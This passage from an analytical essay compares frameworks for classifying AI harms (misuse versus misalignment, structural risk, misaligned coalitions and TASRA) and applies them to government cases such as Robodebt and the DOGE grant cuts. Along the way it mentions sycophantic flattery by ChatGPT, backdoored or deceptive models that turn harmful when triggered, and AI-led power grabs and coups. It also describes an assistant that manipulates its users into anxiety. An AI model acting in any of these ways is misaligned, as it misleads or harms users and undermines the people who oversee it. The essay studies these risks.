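In their account, technology and its surroundings affect each other. AI can put pressure on people who never misuse it. If it helped one country to track another's nuclear submarines, even a defensive government might feel it had to strike first in a crisis, and the fighting might involve no AI. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. The trains worked as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped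 to cause the First World War, though others dispute it. Competition and budgets in turn put pressure on the people who build and use AI, as when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake.

An invented example shows why one well-meaning official may be unable to help. Ten police districts each record 1,000 offences a year and share $10 million in proportion to their records, so each gets $1 million. One chief decides to leave offences that officers find on patrol out of the record, and the district's total drops to 600. Its budget falls to $625,000, while each of the other nine gains about $42,000. If all ten chiefs did the same, each district would get $1 million again. But even if every chief were willing to make the change together, any chief who made it alone would lose funding.

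Whittlestone and the co-author describe structure as a way of looking at any harm, including accidents and misuse, and warn against treating it as a separate category. On this view, the useful questions are how much incentives contributed to a particular harm and how much changing them would help compared with other measures. It makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One of the two later commented that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

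Causes of different kinds can also depend on each other. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a man called Bob whose business will struggle unless he buys an AI system to plan its strategy. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Eventually the AI systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses thriving. This looks like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, like misalignment because the strange goal belongs to the AI, and like an accident because the legislators who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. Grace argues that the outcome depended on both Bob's choice and the AI's goal, so asking which one caused it is pointless. Grey and Segerie also allow for mixtures, such as misuse that makes misalignment possible.

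The humanities grants come closest to Grace's pattern. Judge McMahon suggested that ChatGPT said yes so often because it was telling DOGE what it wanted to hear. Shah and colleagues class this habit, sycophancy, as misalignment, and cite an experiment in which a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated view 80% of the time. If McMahon is right, the cuts involved both a willing misuser and a misaligned model. But DOGE did not need a misaligned model to make cuts, because it also cancelled about 400 grants that had no DEI label. Most of the other systems had no goals of their own, so they cannot test Grace's argument. Governments that hand decisions to more independent AI agents may provide a better test.

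The most far-reaching structural account is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and co-authors proposed in 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, summarises the argument that governments respond to citizens largely because they depend on them. If AI comes to do nearly all the work, governments will need people less and have less reason to look after them. The paper compares this to countries that depend on oil, and argues that their rulers neglect the population because they don't need its labour.

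That comparison has weaknesses. The paper puts Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty, but both are high-income countries. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it remains a responsive democracy. The proposed tax is an awkward remedy too, because legislators would have to pass it while they still depended on voters, and a state that lived on the proceeds would resemble the oil states more than before.

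The government cases offer only weak support for gradual disempowerment. Robodebt, the tax credit audits and the immigration arrests fell mostly on people with little money or political influence, as the theory would predict. But states treated such people badly long before they had computers, and courts and elected governments eventually stopped Robodebt. The IRS's address-matching program is a better small-scale example, because it let officials do without clerks whose cooperation they would once have needed.

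Loss of trust could make correction harder. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a spiral that starts when citizens stop trusting an automated welfare system, as many did with SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting benefit fraud. The agency defends its procedures, citizens give up or resist, and eventually neither side accepts the other's reasons. The spiral is not inevitable. In the Robodebt case, the people who appealed, the tribunal and the Federal Court still agreed on enough for the legal argument to succeed, though only after four years.

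### Does it matter who was in charge?

Richard Ngo suggested dropping the split in a 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argued, in part, that engineers need many of the same tools either way. A company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour can use much of the same technology to monitor its users. A model may become harmful when triggered because it learned to deceive its trainers or because an intruder planted a hidden instruction, and the two are similarly hard to detect.

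Ngo thinks who the actor is matters more for policy than the category. Terrorists and militaries making biological weapons both count as misuse, but the two threats call for opposite policies. Fear of terrorists making them is a reason to restrict open models. A military that makes them will have AI even if open models are restricted, so open models might be more useful to the people defending against it.

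Ngo would replace the split with the idea of a misaligned coalition, a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders usually wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable ones, and setting rules for how governments use them. These measures fit Ngo's idea because all of them could hinder a plot whether a person or an AI led it.

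But courts often need to know who was in charge. McMahon had to establish who was responsible for the humanities cuts before rejecting the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT. Counting coalitions without distinguishing who leads them would also overlook the trade-off in *Misalignment or misuse?* between the danger from AI-led coalitions and the danger from human-led ones.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, take the opposite approach and sort harms entirely by who is accountable. Their scheme covers harm on the scale of a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. It asks up to five questions:

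1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is "criminal weaponization", and if they were, it is "state weaponization".

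Safety engineers use similar trees of questions to make sure that no possible failure is missing from their list. Critch and Russell admit that completeness is not enough, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They consider a scheme useful only if people can use it to identify new risks or helpful measures.

Their fourth type covers harms that fall between carelessness and intent, which is where Robodebt was hard to classify. In their example, a company learns from automated tests that it can gain users by making them cause problems for one another that only its own products can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Robodebt after 2016 was much like this, with budget savings in place of profits.

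The questions need two changes before they suit a government. One is about what the creators wanted, but ChatGPT's creator, OpenAI, had nothing to do with cancelling grants. Another is about whether anyone intended harm, but every lawful fine is intended to harm whoever pays it. Both problems become manageable if the questions are about the operator instead of the creator and count only harm beyond the operator's mandate.

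### The cases side by side

The table applies each scheme to the main cases, using this repaired version of Critch and Russell's questions. A question mark means the answer is contested.

| Case | Narrow split | Broad split | Structural risk | Misaligned coalition | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Neither at first, later close to misuse (?) | Misalignment, later perhaps both | Partly | No | Worse than expected, then willful indifference (?) |
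| Humanities grants | Misuse | Both | No | Close fit | State weaponization |
| Veterans' contracts | Neither | Misalignment | No | No | Worse than expected |
| Tax credit audits | Mostly neither | Misalignment | Partly | No | Worse than expected |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Misalignment, for the bias | Misalignment | No | No | Worse than expected (?) |
| Police predictions | Neither | Misalignment | Yes, for the skewed record | No | Diffusion of responsibility (?) |
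| Woodburn arrests | Misuse (?) | Both (?) | No (?) | (?) | State weaponization (?) |
| ICE's detention tool | Misuse (?) | Both (?) | No (?) | (?) | State weaponization (?) |
| Tax addresses for ICE | Misuse (?) | Both (?) | No | (?) | Willful indifference (?) |
| Police app in Xinjiang | Misuse | Both | No | (?) | State weaponization |

The broad split classifies every case because the system always failed to meet some group's wishes. In the table rows marked "both", an operator did something that the law or the people affected would not accept, so the system also failed to meet their wishes. Adding "misalignment" to "misuse" in these rows gives no one anything more to fix.

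Disputed facts and law explain most of the question marks in the three immigration rows. The government has appealed against the Woodburn ruling, ICE denies that its New York office had a no-release policy, and an IRS official approved the transfer of addresses. No way of sorting harms could settle these disputes. But the structural cell for the detention tool is open because incentives within the agency may be the cause if, as lawyers allege, the New York office went on detaining almost everyone under another president. The Woodburn team's daily arrest target was also an incentive, but one agency could have dropped it, so it does not meet the strict definition of a structural risk.

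The word "illegitimate" makes the coalition column hard to apply. The humanities grants fit best, because the court found that DOGE had made decisions that Congress gave to the agency's chairperson. The authorities in Xinjiang already held power and would call their use of it legitimate. Critics need an outside standard to answer them, as they do when they call the system misuse.

Two of the contested cells in the last column show limits of the accountability questions. One company was behind PredPol, which suggests the category "worse than expected". But many officers and residents produced the skewed crime record over many years, and Critch and Russell classify a very similar story as diffusion of responsibility. In that story, employers turn away people whose predicted risk of arrest is high. Some of the unemployed steal to get by, and police using the same algorithm arrest more of them,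 which seems to confirm its predictions.

The Amsterdam case is a bigger problem for the scheme, because the scheme's questions cover whether people foresaw a danger but not what they did about it. The city knew that a fraud model might discriminate. If that counts as expecting a substantial risk, the scheme classifies the case as "willful indifference", even though the city tested for bias, ran a trial and then scrapped the model.

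### Which schemes point to a remedy

The narrow split gives a settled label in three of the ten rows, a contested one in four, and little or nothing in the other three. Its usual remedies are less useful than its labels. Monitoring prompts would not have saved the humanities grants, and no developer was going to cut off police access in Xinjiang. The main success is Amsterdam, where the bias was a fault in the model and testing on real applicants revealed it.

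Looking for incentives turns up useful measures more often, even in rows where "structural risk" is the wrong label. It draws attention to the cost of audits and the shortage of experienced staff at the IRS, and to the arrest target in Oregon. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) offers a practical version of this approach from safety science. (AUC is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart.) The paper distinguishes a harmful outcome from a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm but hasn't yet, and argues that the best protection is a design without the hazard. Accepting averaged income as proof of a debt was a hazard, and a rule against it would have worked without anyone first deciding whether the minister or the software was to blame.

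The idea of a misaligned coalition does not help in the five rows where nobody was seeking power. It is more useful where officials bypassed a person whose consent they would otherwise have needed, as the Treasury did at the IRS, because it suggests giving such people legal protection.

Critch and Russell's questions place the cases best, mainly because they allow Robodebt to move from one type to another as officials learned more. Critch and Russell's remedies are uneven. In their example of technology that turns out worse than expected, an email assistant learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. Its creators wish they had asked users how they felt, separately from measuring how much they used the assistant. The same advice would have helped the IRS, which counted unanswered letters as successful audits.

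They recommend outside audits and AI that people can interpret as remedies for willful indifference. An outside audit might have ended Robodebt sooner, but interpretability would have added little because the calculation, dividing by 26, was already easy to understand. Their discussion of state weaponization is the least helpful for these cases. The definition mentions law enforcement, but the remedies all concern war, such as AI that helps countries negotiate treaties.

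### What the word "structural" can hide

The structural perspective leads to so many remedies partly because every harm has some incentive behind it. That breadth is also its main weakness, because almost any row in the table could be moved into the structural column, along with the officials named in the case.

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, raised this problem in reply to Krueger. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a reasonable concern but worried about the opposite error. If people blame a disaster on careless developers, they may think that more careful developers would be enough, while the incentives continue to reward carelessness.

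The inquiry into Robodebt avoided both errors. It referred individuals for possible legal action and recommended a permanent body to monitor automated decisions. An account that covered only the pressure to save money could have been entirely accurate and still left out the officials who disregarded legal advice.

In a government, someone has often chosen the incentive. In the invented example, no chief could afford to correct the crime records alone, but whoever wrote the funding formula could have changed it for all ten districts. In Oregon, someone told the team to aim for eight arrests a day. A structural explanation of such cases is incomplete until it names the person or body that set the incentive and could change it. Sometimes there is no such person or body, as when emergency calls in Milwaukee fell after a police beating. That drop came from thousands of separate decisions, which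 no official could have reversed with an order.
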